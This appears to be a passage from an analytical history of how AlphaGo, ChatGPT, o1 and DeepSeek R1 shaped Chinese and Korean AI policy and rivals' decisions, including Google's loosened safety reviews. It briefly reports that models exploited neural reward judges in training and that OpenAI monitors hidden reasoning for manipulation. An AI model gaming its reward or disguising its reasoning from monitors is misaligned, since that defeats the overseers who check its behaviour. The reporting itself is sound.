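The Ministry of Science and Technology commissioned the academy to draw up a medium- and long-term strategy for leading in AI by 2030. At a meeting on 1 September 2016, the academy founded an expert committee and discussed what the strategy should contain. Fudan University's notice of the meeting, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), reports that the idea was approved by "the governor of China", an awkward translation that presumably refers to a national leader.

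The experts planned to start with big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous unmanned systems. Pan's article proposed nearly the same directions. They are also the first five of the eight areas of basic theory in the plan that the State Council issued the following July, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). In those five areas, at least, the national plan derives from a study that began before AlphaGo's first public result.

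The study's status changed after the Seoul match. In December 2015 it was a project of an advisory academy. By September 2016 a ministry had ordered a strategy from the academy with high-level approval, and the aim was to lead the world, whereas the three-year plan issued that May had aimed at parity. If the match influenced the government's civilian AI policy, it probably did so during these months, by making officials more willing to listen to people who already wanted a national programme. The dates fit this account, but they also fit a study that moved through the bureaucracy at its ordinary pace.

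China's megaprojects are technologies that the government selects for long-term, large-scale funding. In July 2016, four months after the match, officials announced 15 of them and left AI out. They may have settled the list earlier and been slow to reopen it, which would explain why they added AI only in February 2017. Still, the omission is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government reconsidered everything in March. Ding also notes a cynical view that megaprojects repackage programmes ministries already run, so AI's promotion may have brought less new money than the title suggests.

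There were other signs that AI was becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government. A five-year plan for emerging industries placed AI sixth among 69 major tasks. In February 2017 the government's economic planning agency said it would fund a national deep-learning laboratory under Baidu. That year Premier Li Keqiang included AI in the government's annual work report for the first time. In June the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry. All of this came before the national plan, and most of it came before the match against Ke Jie.

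The drafters completed the plan on 8 July 2017, six weeks after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo, and the State Council released it on 20 July. Six weeks is very little time to write a plan that ranges from quantum computing to smart fisheries, and the experts had been working on it since the previous September, so the Wuzhen match can at most have affected the final wording or the release date.

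Under the plan, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some fields by 2025, and China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when related industries were to reach 10 trillion. Ding calculated that the core industry would have to grow tenfold in three years to meet the first target, based on a market research firm's estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017.

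The State Council's plan does not mention AlphaGo. The Council gave international competition, economic growth, public services and national security as its reasons, and named the three-year plan of 2016 as part of the existing foundation. One entry in the plan's list of machine-learning topics, translated as "deep intensive learning", is evidently deep reinforcement learning, the method AlphaGo used to improve by playing against itself. The omission of AlphaGo is weak evidence on its own, because a government announcing that it meant to lead the world would hardly want to begin with a defeat by a program from a company it blocked. But the plan's contents also show little sign that the government was trying to build an answer to AlphaGo.

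Ding concluded that it was a myth that Chinese AI policy began with the plan. In his view, the plan formalised an existing focus and made it unmistakable. He still called AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol one turning point in how China saw AI. The two claims are compatible, because a government can begin to take an existing policy more seriously.

### Washington's example and a ministry's interests

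Some analysts think the drafters of China's plan were responding to the US government. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and Baidu searches for the subject rose sharply again. Ding relays the observation that the Chinese plan resembles these reports closely enough to suggest its drafters knew them well. A book by scholars at the technology company Tencent and a government research institute surveyed foreign AI strategies and ranked the United States first for the number it had published. The book described China as following the United States and Canada in issuing a national strategy.

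The plan supports this reading. It describes the major developed countries as treating AI as "a major strategy to enhance national competitiveness and protect national security" and hurrying to release their own plans. On this account, the competitive pressure came from another government's intentions as well as from AlphaGo's abilities. China learned from a policy announcement, much as Korolev did when he took Hagerty's promise of an American satellite as a reason to hurry.

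The White House reports cannot have been the source of the project or its target year, because the ministry had already commissioned a strategy to lead in AI by 2030 when the academy's experts met on 1 September, at least a month before the first report. The reports could have influenced the passages on ethics, employment and safety, and helped the academy's supporters win megaproject status in February. Ding treats American influence as a reasonable hypothesis and warns against assuming that Chinese officials interpreted events as Americans would.

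Bureaucratic interest explains why the plan took the form it did, which neither AlphaGo nor Washington explains. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis the plan's translators published alongside it, does not mention AlphaGo. In the first part, Rogier Creemers traced the plan to a habit of central planning in which leaders identify the country's main problem and then derive a long series of smaller tasks from it. Since Deng Xiaoping's time, he wrote, they had looked to science and technology for solutions. In the second part, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology was the driving force, because it was losing influence and could use AI to stay relevant.

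The three-year plan of 2016 divided responsibility among four agencies. The State Council's later plan created an implementation office within the Ministry of Science and Technology and did not mention the other three agencies' earlier role. According to Ding, the office had 15 member bodies by the time it opened, and the industry ministry had meanwhile issued its own action plan.

A ministry that wants a larger role still has to argue for it. AlphaGo would have provided a good argument in the summer of 2016, and the White House reports would have provided another that autumn. The explanations can all be partly true. Several causes may each have been enough to produce the result, though the documents do not prove that any one of them would have been.

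### The army's reading of the match

The military response is easier to connect to AlphaGo because Chinese officers discussed the match by name. In April 2016, a month after Lee Sedol's defeat, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, attended a workshop on what the match implied for military command and decision-making. Kania describes the workshop as part of a series of high-level seminars and symposiums. She observes that the People's Liberation Army, which usually draws lessons from other countries' wars, was in this case drawing them from a game.

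AlphaGo interested the officers because it suggested that a machine might be able to do a commander's work. Armies already used computers to guide missiles and process signals, but strategists had regarded judgement in a complicated contest as a human task. AlphaGo appeared to exercise such judgement better than a master. Some of the thinkers Kania studied inferred that AI would take over part of command. They expected fighting to become too fast for people to keep pace, which would make a human in the decision loop a liability.

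The match showed that a machine could play Go better than the best humans. The officers took it as evidence of what machines could do in military command, which goes well beyond anything DeepMind had shown or claimed. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games. A commander has partial and often false information, and cannot rehearse a war in the same way.

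The Chinese military was interested in AI before AlphaGo. In 2014 the US Department of Defense announced its "Third Offset" strategy to keep its military advantage through new technology. Ding reports that the Chinese military responded by revising its modernisation plans to invest more in AI. The 2016 seminars gave that interest a clearer focus. Kania quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology work, on a coming era of "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for warfare built around AI.

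The subject of the April workshop also appears in the 2017 plan. In the section on cooperation between civilian and military research, the State Council called for AI to support "command and decision-making", wargames and defence equipment. This is the plan's closest sign of AlphaGo's influence, but it is weak evidence, because command was an obvious military use of AI and American planners were discussing it too. Seminars and speeches are also better evidence of what officers were thinking about than of what they bought.

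Kania wrote the third part of the translators' analysis two months after her article on AlphaGo. In it she attributed the national plan to China's wish to depend less on foreign technology, and she discussed the army's ambitions without mentioning the match again. She evidently thought AlphaGo mattered to military thinking but did not need it to explain the civilian plan.

### South Korea's trillion won

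The South Korean government acted much faster. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game in Seoul, it announced that it would invest 1 trillion won, about $860 million, in AI research over five years. The programme included a new research institute backed by some of the country's largest companies, including Samsung, LG and Hyundai. President Park Geun-hye told reporters that South Korea was, ironically, lucky to have learned the importance of AI before it was too late, thanks to the "AlphaGo shock".

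The South Korean case is a cleaner test than the Chinese one. The head of the government stated the connection when she announced the money, whereas in China's case it has to be inferred from anonymous advisers. There was also far less time for other causes to intervene, because South Korea's announcement came two days after the Seoul match. China's plan came sixteen months after it, and in that time there were an academy's strategy, three White House reports and a struggle between ministries.

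Park credited the match with drawing attention to AI. She did not say that DeepMind had taught Korean engineers how to build anything, and those engineers could have read the method in *Nature* in January. The government made no such announcement then, but made one in March, after a national champion had lost four games out of five in Seoul in front of the country's press. The gap between January and March separates the effect of a public demonstration from the effect of publishing a method about as well as any historical case can.

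Park's statement is good evidence that the match affected the timing and publicity of the fund, but weaker evidence that the fund would not otherwise have existed. Officials can hardly have designed a five-year programme with an institute and corporate partners in two days, so some of it was probably ready or in preparation. The headline sum could also include money that the government would have spent anyway. Park also had political reasons to be seen responding, since parliamentary elections were due on 13 April.

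South Korea's reaction makes the Chinese claim more plausible, because it shows that a Go match could lead a government in the region to announce large sums. But the South Korean case doesn't easily apply to China, because Lee Sedol was Korean, the match took place in Seoul, and South Korea's president could announce a fund without waiting for a long national planning process. The Chinese government had almost finished a plan for AI applications when the match took place, and it issued that plan in May with no visible changes.

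### What AlphaGo changed in China

AlphaGo most likely raised the priority of AI among officials who had seen it as one useful technology among many. AI had been the eleventh item in an internet policy, and within two years it had its own national strategy. Specialists already knew that machine learning was advancing, but the press and ministers with no technical training could understand a Go match at once. The advisers' testimony is most believable on this point because they were describing how politicians reacted.

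The Seoul match may also have brought China's strategy forward. Without it, the academy would still have finished its study, and the White House reports would still have given its supporters a fresh argument that autumn. But the commission from the science ministry might have come some months later, or with a less ambitious goal than leading the world. No document settles this, though AI was missing from the megaprojects in July 2016, four months after the match, which is evidence against crediting AlphaGo with the whole 2017 plan.

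The evidence is widest for the match's effect on public support. It produced the year's largest rise in Baidu searches for AI, and Lee saw the enthusiasm spread among investors and founders. Companies responded too, and Tencent's Go program, Fine Art, won an international computer Go tournament in Tokyo in March 2017. That win also shows how quickly a well-funded laboratory could use what DeepMind had published. Officials who wanted to spend money on AI in late 2016 had both public awareness and industry demand.

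The AlphaGo match made it visible to people who had not been paying attention that China really was behind in AI. Sputnik, by contrast, had misled many Americans into thinking that their country was behind. Ding built a rough index of each country's chips, data, research and AI companies, on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. The State Council's list of China's weaknesses included original research, advanced chips and skilled people. AlphaGo did not start the academy's study, the Internet Plus policy, the army's investment in AI or the lobbying by technology companies.

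## ChatGPT and the response inside Google

Many of the officials who reacted to AlphaGo had paid little attention to machine learning before the Seoul match. Google's researchers, by contrast, had published the main invention behind ChatGPT five years before its launch, and the company had a chatbot that it had repeatedly decided not to release. Its managers learned almost nothing from the launch about what was technically possible, yet three weeks later the press was reporting a code red at Google.

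### The chatbots Google held back

In 2017 Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", a paper describing the transformer, a neural network that weighs each word in a passage against the others. The T in ChatGPT stands for "transformer". Goldman (2025) points out in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that every modern large language model (a program that writes by predicting the next piece of text) depends on the transformer.

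Google's own chatbot began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. The Wall Street Journal reported its history in March 2023, in an article that Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. De Freitas's team publicly described the first version, Meena, in a 2020 research paper, which said they had trained it on 40 billion words of social-media conversation. The team wanted to release Meena, even if only in a limited form. OpenAI had recently given researchers a version of its model GPT-2 while withholding it from the public. According to Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's product manager until 2020, Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

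Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, then joined the project. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it at the company's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Anyone in the industry could see from this demonstration, eighteen months before ChatGPT, that fluent chatbots were feasible. But the public could not use LaMDA, so neither Google nor its competitors found out how many people wanted to.

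De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay, without promising a release, but they left in late 2021 to found Character, a chatbot company. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, said the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claim that LaMDA was sentient began causing controversy internally. That August, Google let consumers try a restricted version through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had also built a chatbot, Claude, and kept it from the public.

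Google gave several reasons for its caution. A spokesman told the Journal that a research prototype was a long way from a reliable product that people could safely use every day. LaMDA-based tools sometimes made things up, and had recommended restaurants that did not exist. Staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into praising Hitler. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* quotes John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, as saying that Google had hesitated because it "didn't think it was really ready for a product yet".

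The company also had commercial reasons to hold back. Alphabet took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising, and a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Google could also be liable if that answer was harmful or plagiarised. A Washington Post report, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), set out these concerns. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until her disputed departure in 2020, argued in the report that the company had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who left Google in 2022, said much the same to the Post in May 2023, in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. He thought Google had been unwilling to undermine its existing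 revenue rather than cautious. Gebru had a grievance and Suleyman was launching a competing chatbot that week, but both knew the company well.

At an all-hands meeting in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, a question was raised about whether the chatbot represented a "missed opportunity" for Google. Some employees worried that the company was falling behind even though it had similar technology, according to 9to5Google (2022). Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google faced far more "reputational risk" from wrong information and had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo understood the executives to mean that Google did not plan to rush its models out to the public.

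### From code red to Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and more than a million people had used it by 5 December. That day, *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (Carpenter, 2022) asked whether it threatened Google. On 21 December The New York Times, drawing on an internal memo and a recording, reported that Google's management had declared a code red. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) said an executive had told the newspaper that the company's response was "make or break".

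Google assigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to work on building and releasing AI products until a conference expected the following May. Li reports in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* that the plans included image generators and a version of LaMDA for business customers. One idea for limiting the damage from errors was to cap a prototype at 500,000 users. Pichai also called in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their executive posts in 2019. Tabahriti reports in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that they met executives to discuss the company's AI strategy.

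Bloomberg's sources said the code red required Google to add generative AI within months to every major product with more than a billion users. In *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, The Decoder's summary of the Bloomberg report, one employee compares the dozens of resulting projects to throwing spaghetti at the wall. Pichai was reportedly working on the features of individual products. But a Google spokesperson said the company had mainly encouraged more staff to test its AI products and that most employees spent no extra time on AI.

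Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. The promotional video contained a factual error, and on 9 February The Guardian reported that the mistake had sent the company's shares plummeting. After a demo that Mollman (2023) called "demoralizing", employees questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead about the company's plans at another all-hands meeting on 2 March. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's release.

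In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Pichai said the merger would "accelerate our progress in AI". Google Brain had worked rather like a university department, and Dean, who ran it, had encouraged its researchers to publish. But in February he had told them to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. He said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Much of the information about methods had therefore flowed from Google to OpenAI before ChatGPT, and Google responded to the demonstration partly by publishing less.

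### What happened to safety review

The evidence that Google accepted more risk comes mainly from three newspapers that interviewed its employees between January and May 2023. The New York Times reported in January on an internal presentation that described a "green lane" for approving AI products more quickly and a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would take. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers for an investigation that Insurance Journal republished as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The workers said senior leaders had concluded in December that the public might forgive flaws in new products if Google called them "experiments".

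Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, convened its responsible innovation group that month and told members that some compromises might be necessary. The company scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Gennai said products would still need 100 per cent for child safety, but might need only "80, 85 percent, or something" for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, instead of 99.

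Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, gave similar instructions to the council of executives that reviewed advanced technology. The New York Times heard a recording of Gennai describing the meeting to her staff and quoted it in an April article, which Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. By her account, Walker called AI "the company priority", asked for concerns, added "Let's get in line", and told the executives to fast-track projects. Some replied that they would maintain safety standards.

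Bard was the first big test of these instructions. Staff who tried it before release found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill. In February an employee posted an internal message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. According to the Times's sources, Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks before the document went further.

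Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders from product, research and business had decided on a limited launch, with disclaimers and further safeguards. She also said that, because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should proceed. Calling Bard an "experiment" therefore limited what reviewers could recommend, as well as affecting what the public might forgive.

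Google's spokesman Brian Gabriel said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company had done hundreds of reviews since 2018. Some employees agreed, at least about Bard, which they thought was safer than competing chatbots. In early 2023 two Google teams drew up about 20 policy priorities for Bard, which one employee described as "reasonably clear and relatively robust".

Many of the accusers were anonymous, and the newspapers may have interviewed some of the same people, so the number of interviews may overstate the amount of independent evidence. The recording and Gennai's own statements are harder to dismiss. They establish that Google lowered at least one threshold for release and hurried its reviews, but determining how much harm followed would require evidence about what Bard did once people were using it.

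Google's safety staff had also been losing influence before ChatGPT. Gebru and her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, left in 2020 and 2021 in a dispute over research, and two employees told Bloomberg that most product reviews were voluntary. The January 2023 layoffs removed at least three members of the responsible AI team, but they cut about 12,000 jobs across the company. ChatGPT changed the executives' attitude to risk. Their earlier caution, more than any formal veto by reviewers, had kept LaMDA from the public.

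The main technical objection to releasing LaMDA also remained. On 16 April 2023 Pichai told *60 Minutes* that nobody had solved hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up. Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*, quote him as saying that "all models do have this as an issue". By its own measures, Google had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. But if reliability had been the only obstacle, ChatGPT's launch would have given the company no reason to release Bard in March. Gebru's and Suleyman's commercial explanation fits the timing better.

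### Demand, standing and forgiveness

Google's managers could learn from ChatGPT that people wanted a general chatbot, that Google now appeared to be behind, and that a company could release a chatbot with obvious flaws without ruining itself.

ChatGPT gave Google new evidence of demand. Google employees had been writing memos for years about adding chat to search, but they could not show in a memo that a million people would sign up. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had released a chatbot called Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT, and the public had shown little interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Blenderbot was "boring" because Meta had made it safe. For instance, it changed the subject if a user brought up religion. Blenderbot's failure could easily have persuaded a cautious manager that there was little demand for chatbots. After ChatGPT, Dean told staff that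 the conversational approach "really strikes a need that people seem to have".

Outsiders had long regarded Google as the leader in AI research, which made the news about its standing uncomfortable. An employee who attended Dean's February meeting said that "OpenAI was beating us at our own game". Many of Google's researchers had already left for start-ups, some because they were frustrated that it would not release what they built. If Google appeared to be behind, it could lose more staff and investors' confidence as well as searches. In late January 2023 it published samples from MusicLM, a system that generates music from written descriptions. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) cited the MusicLM paper in predicting that Google and Meta might become less restrained as they tried to show they had not fallen behind. If that was Google's motive, it was responding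 to ChatGPT with a capability demonstration of its own.

The evidence on whether the public would tolerate flaws was less clear. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a tool for summarising science, after three days in November 2022. Then ChatGPT made frequent factual errors and people kept using it. A Google employee thought the public forgave OpenAI because it was new and had "fewer sins to pay for". If so, Google could not count on the same forgiveness, as Dean also argued to staff. Google called Bard an "experiment" to try to get it anyway. Investors reacted badly to the error in Bard's video, so Dean's worry was reasonable.

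A calculation with invented numbers shows how these lessons could combine. Suppose Google's managers expect a chatbot to bring in 10 units of profit, but see a 30 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost 100. They would lose 20 on average by launching, so they hold back. Evidence of demand might raise the expected profit to 25, and evidence of public forgiveness might lower the chance of a scandal to 20 per cent. Competitive pressure, including the harm from appearing to be behind, might mean they would lose 15 by holding back, a loss that launching would prevent.

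| What has changed | Result of launching | Result of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | 0 | Hold back |
| Demand only | −5 | 0 | Hold back |
| Forgiveness only | −10 | 0 | Hold back |
| Competitive pressure only | −20 | −15 | Hold back |
| Demand and forgiveness | 5 | 0 | Launch |
| Demand and competitive pressure | −5 | −15 | Launch |
| Forgiveness and competitive pressure | −10 | −15 | Launch |

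With these numbers, it takes at least two changes, and any two are enough. One change could be enough with different numbers, and nobody outside Google knows the real ones. The calculation leaves out whether a chatbot was feasible because the managers already had one.

The order of events fits a combination of causes. At the all-hands meeting, Dean accepted that demand was real but still argued for moving slowly, and the press reported the code red about a week later. This is only weak evidence, because he may have been reassuring staff while his colleagues prepared a faster response. Competitive pressure was probably the largest influence, because ChatGPT threatened search, the business that funded everything else, and the executive who called the response "make or break" was talking about search.

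### Microsoft's investment and the new Bing

Microsoft's involvement makes it harder to isolate ChatGPT's effect on Google. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and it owned Bing, a search engine that competed with Google's. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, according to Fortune (2023). On 7 February it presented a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said afterwards that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

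Google's code red came in December, before the January investment and the new Bing, so neither could have caused it. Managers were responding to a chatbot that was already attracting users. They could also guess that Microsoft would use its partner's technology in search, and ChatGPT would have frightened them less if OpenAI had lacked such a backer.

The new Bing probably explains why Google announced Bard when it did, one day before Microsoft's event. Search Engine Land called the introduction rushed. Two days after the announcement, Google showed more of Bard at an event in Paris that it said it had originally planned for regional search features. Press reports had speculated about a release in May, although ITPro noted that nobody outside Google knew whether it had changed its schedule. If Google did hurry to get ahead of Microsoft, that may also have contributed to the error in the video.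 Investors were comparing the two companies when they sold Google's shares, so the fall in price reflected more than the mistake. The Journal found that both companies' previews that month contained errors.

Microsoft was also preparing a chatbot before the public had seen ChatGPT. Its ethics staff wrote about the dangers of the planned product in spring 2022. Nadella tried a new OpenAI model that summer, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October Microsoft moved most of one of its largest AI ethics teams to other groups. Google would therefore probably have faced a chatbot in Bing even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, though perhaps later and without proof that a million people would use one within a week. The reorganisation also shows that a large company could weaken its ethics staff before ChatGPT gave it a reason to hurry.

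### Baidu's different position

Baidu, the largest Chinese search company, announced in February 2023 that it would release a chatbot called Ernie Bot, and presented it on 16 March, five days before Google opened Bard to users. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so Baidu was losing few searches to it, although domestic competitors might build something similar. Baidu had been developing its own language models since 2019 but had nothing the public regarded as equal to ChatGPT. Evidence about whether and how its approach could produce a chatbot of that quality therefore probably mattered more to Baidu than to Google, while evidence of public demand was useful to both. OpenAI had published part of the method in early 2022, in a paper on training models with human ratings of their answers, a technique that Baidu said it also used.

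### Pichai and Hassabis on the episode

At a conference held by the software company Salesforce in October 2025, Pichai looked back on ChatGPT's launch. "Contrary to what people outside felt, I was excited," he said, according to Gupta (2025), in *Sundar Pichai reveals how it felt when OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Google*. He credited OpenAI for releasing its chatbot first. NDTV reported that he compared ChatGPT to YouTube, which "came out of nowhere" in 2006 while Google was working on video search. He thought that "in a different world" Google would have launched its own chatbot perhaps a few months later, but that the chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google.

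Pichai's account matches what Google told staff and reporters about reliability at the time, and Lemoine also said the company had planned a full public release of LaMDA for the end of 2022. But Google had considered and rejected releases since 2020, so it might have rejected this one too. Pichai was also speaking after Google had largely recovered, when it was easier to be generous to OpenAI. Excitement is compatible with a code red, but the employees who described the winter of 2022 to reporters mostly remembered pressure.

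In the months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis spoke publicly more about the technology than about OpenAI. In an interview with *Time* in January 2023, he urged competitors to be more careful and compared many people in the field to experimentalists who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. Google sped up despite his warning, and by early May he was running the merged laboratory it had created to move faster. He told a conference that month that human-level AI might be "just a few years, maybe … a decade away".

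### OpenAI's code red

Three years after ChatGPT's release, the positions were reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and put it into many of its products on the first day, including search, where the company said it had never deployed a model so quickly. The model scored well on benchmarks for mathematics, programming and handling images alongside text. Google's Gemini service had reached 650 million monthly users in October. On 1 December Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in an internal memo. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, in a passage published by the technology news site The Information and quoted by Goldman.

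Altman moved resources to improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including OpenAI's plans for advertising. The company was postponing a new source of income to protect its existing product, even though it was spending heavily and counting on raising another $100 billion. It expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT that year, and investors needed to believe that the product would keep its 800 million weekly users.

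Altman also told staff that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that the model had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI must have done most of the work on that model before the memo, so the code red could at most have sped up its release. Google had been in a similar position in December 2022, when it had already built LaMDA. But Google's code red affected release decisions more, because its managers had been refusing to release a chatbot to the general public, whereas OpenAI already had one in use and was deciding which improvements to make first.

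## DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos: one model published, one withheld

OpenAI let the public use ChatGPT from the first day, so Google could see what the system did and how many people wanted it. A developer worried about imitation can reveal less. OpenAI did so in September 2024, when it sold access to its o1 model but hid the model's reasoning. Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it announced what Claude Mythos Preview could do but kept the model from almost everyone. DeepSeek did the opposite in January 2025, when it published its R1 model and most of its method.

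| What an outsider could get | o1, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of the system | Yes, an early version | Yes | Selected partners only |
| Full reasoning text | No, only a summary | Yes | No |
| Training method | In outline | In detail, apart from the data | No |
| The model itself | No | Yes | No |

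Access to a model helps rivals partly because it allows distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A company can train its model on a competitor's answers to a million questions, and this works best when the answers include the reasoning.

### What OpenAI showed with o1

o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the rewards it receives for good ones. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 9 per cent.

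A competitor could learn more from two graphs in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) than from the score. One plotted o1's accuracy against the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other plotted it against the computing time used for each answer. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, so a laboratory deciding how to use its computers could see that more training and more time per answer had each helped over the whole range OpenAI tested.

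OpenAI withheld nearly everything else. It did not describe the training algorithm or the data, and it showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw reasoning. Its stated reasons for hiding the reasoning included "competitive advantage" and that it might want to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating someone, which would work only if nobody had trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

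Outsiders drew the main lesson anyway. According to *o1 a technical primer*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, OpenAI had found "the simplest possible way to incorporate search into LLMs, and it worked". It had trained the model to do the searching in its own written reasoning, rather than attaching a separate search program, as a Go-playing system does. A laboratory deciding between simple and elaborate approaches now had good reason to try the simple one first.

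### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, its own general language model, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. In mathematics, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, and the model received a separate reward for setting out its reasoning in the right format.

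Each answer's score was its reward minus the average for the group of 16, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards varied. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all are properly formatted. Without the format reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those with positive scores. DeepSeek calls this group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The usual method needs a second large model to predict how well an answer will turn out, and GRPO saves that computation by comparing the answers with one another.

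The first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent accuracy on the 2024 AIME over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work, although DeepSeek had given it no human examples of reasoning in this training. Its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added rounds of training on more readable examples to produce R1.

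R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2 for o1. DeepSeek also tested both models on the 2025 exam, which came out after R1's training and so could not have been in its training data. o1 scored 80 per cent on that exam and R1 scored 75. R1 had roughly matched o1 in competition mathematics about four months after OpenAI announced o1.

DeepSeek also told competitors what to avoid. It did not use a neural network to judge answers to the reasoning problems, because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. This warning can save another laboratory months of failed experiments, and outsiders could not have learned it from R1's scores.

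A revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September after peer review, which is rare for a commercial model. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* said that through peer review, "DeepSeek basically showed its hand". But *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* objected that the main text gave the training data a single sentence. The supplement gives more detail, including the numbers of mathematics questions (26,000) and programming-contest questions (17,000). DeepSeek released only samples of the data, however, so anyone repeating the work would have had to collect their own problems.

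### What DeepSeek already had

R1 depended on work that DeepSeek had not copied from o1. Its staff had introduced GRPO in a 2024 paper, and the company credits one of them, Junxiao Song, with proposing it and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. A project of that size had almost certainly begun before OpenAI announced o1 in September.

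DeepSeek does not present R1 as a reply to OpenAI. The revised paper mentions o1 only in score comparisons, not in the introduction or the description of the method. DeepSeek says it made its main decision, to skip human examples, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model discovers. This is weak evidence of what the engineers were thinking in the autumn of 2024, because they revised the paper afterwards and any company would like to be seen as original. They had seen o1's results, since they measured R1 against them.

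DeepSeek therefore had a suitable algorithm and nearly had a strong base model. It may have lacked only the assurance that a great deal of reinforcement learning would be worthwhile, and OpenAI's graphs provided it. This is the feasibility effect Wiener described, in this case on an unusually well-prepared rival. But DeepSeek might have run the experiment without seeing the graphs, and its earlier work explains why it could finish so soon.

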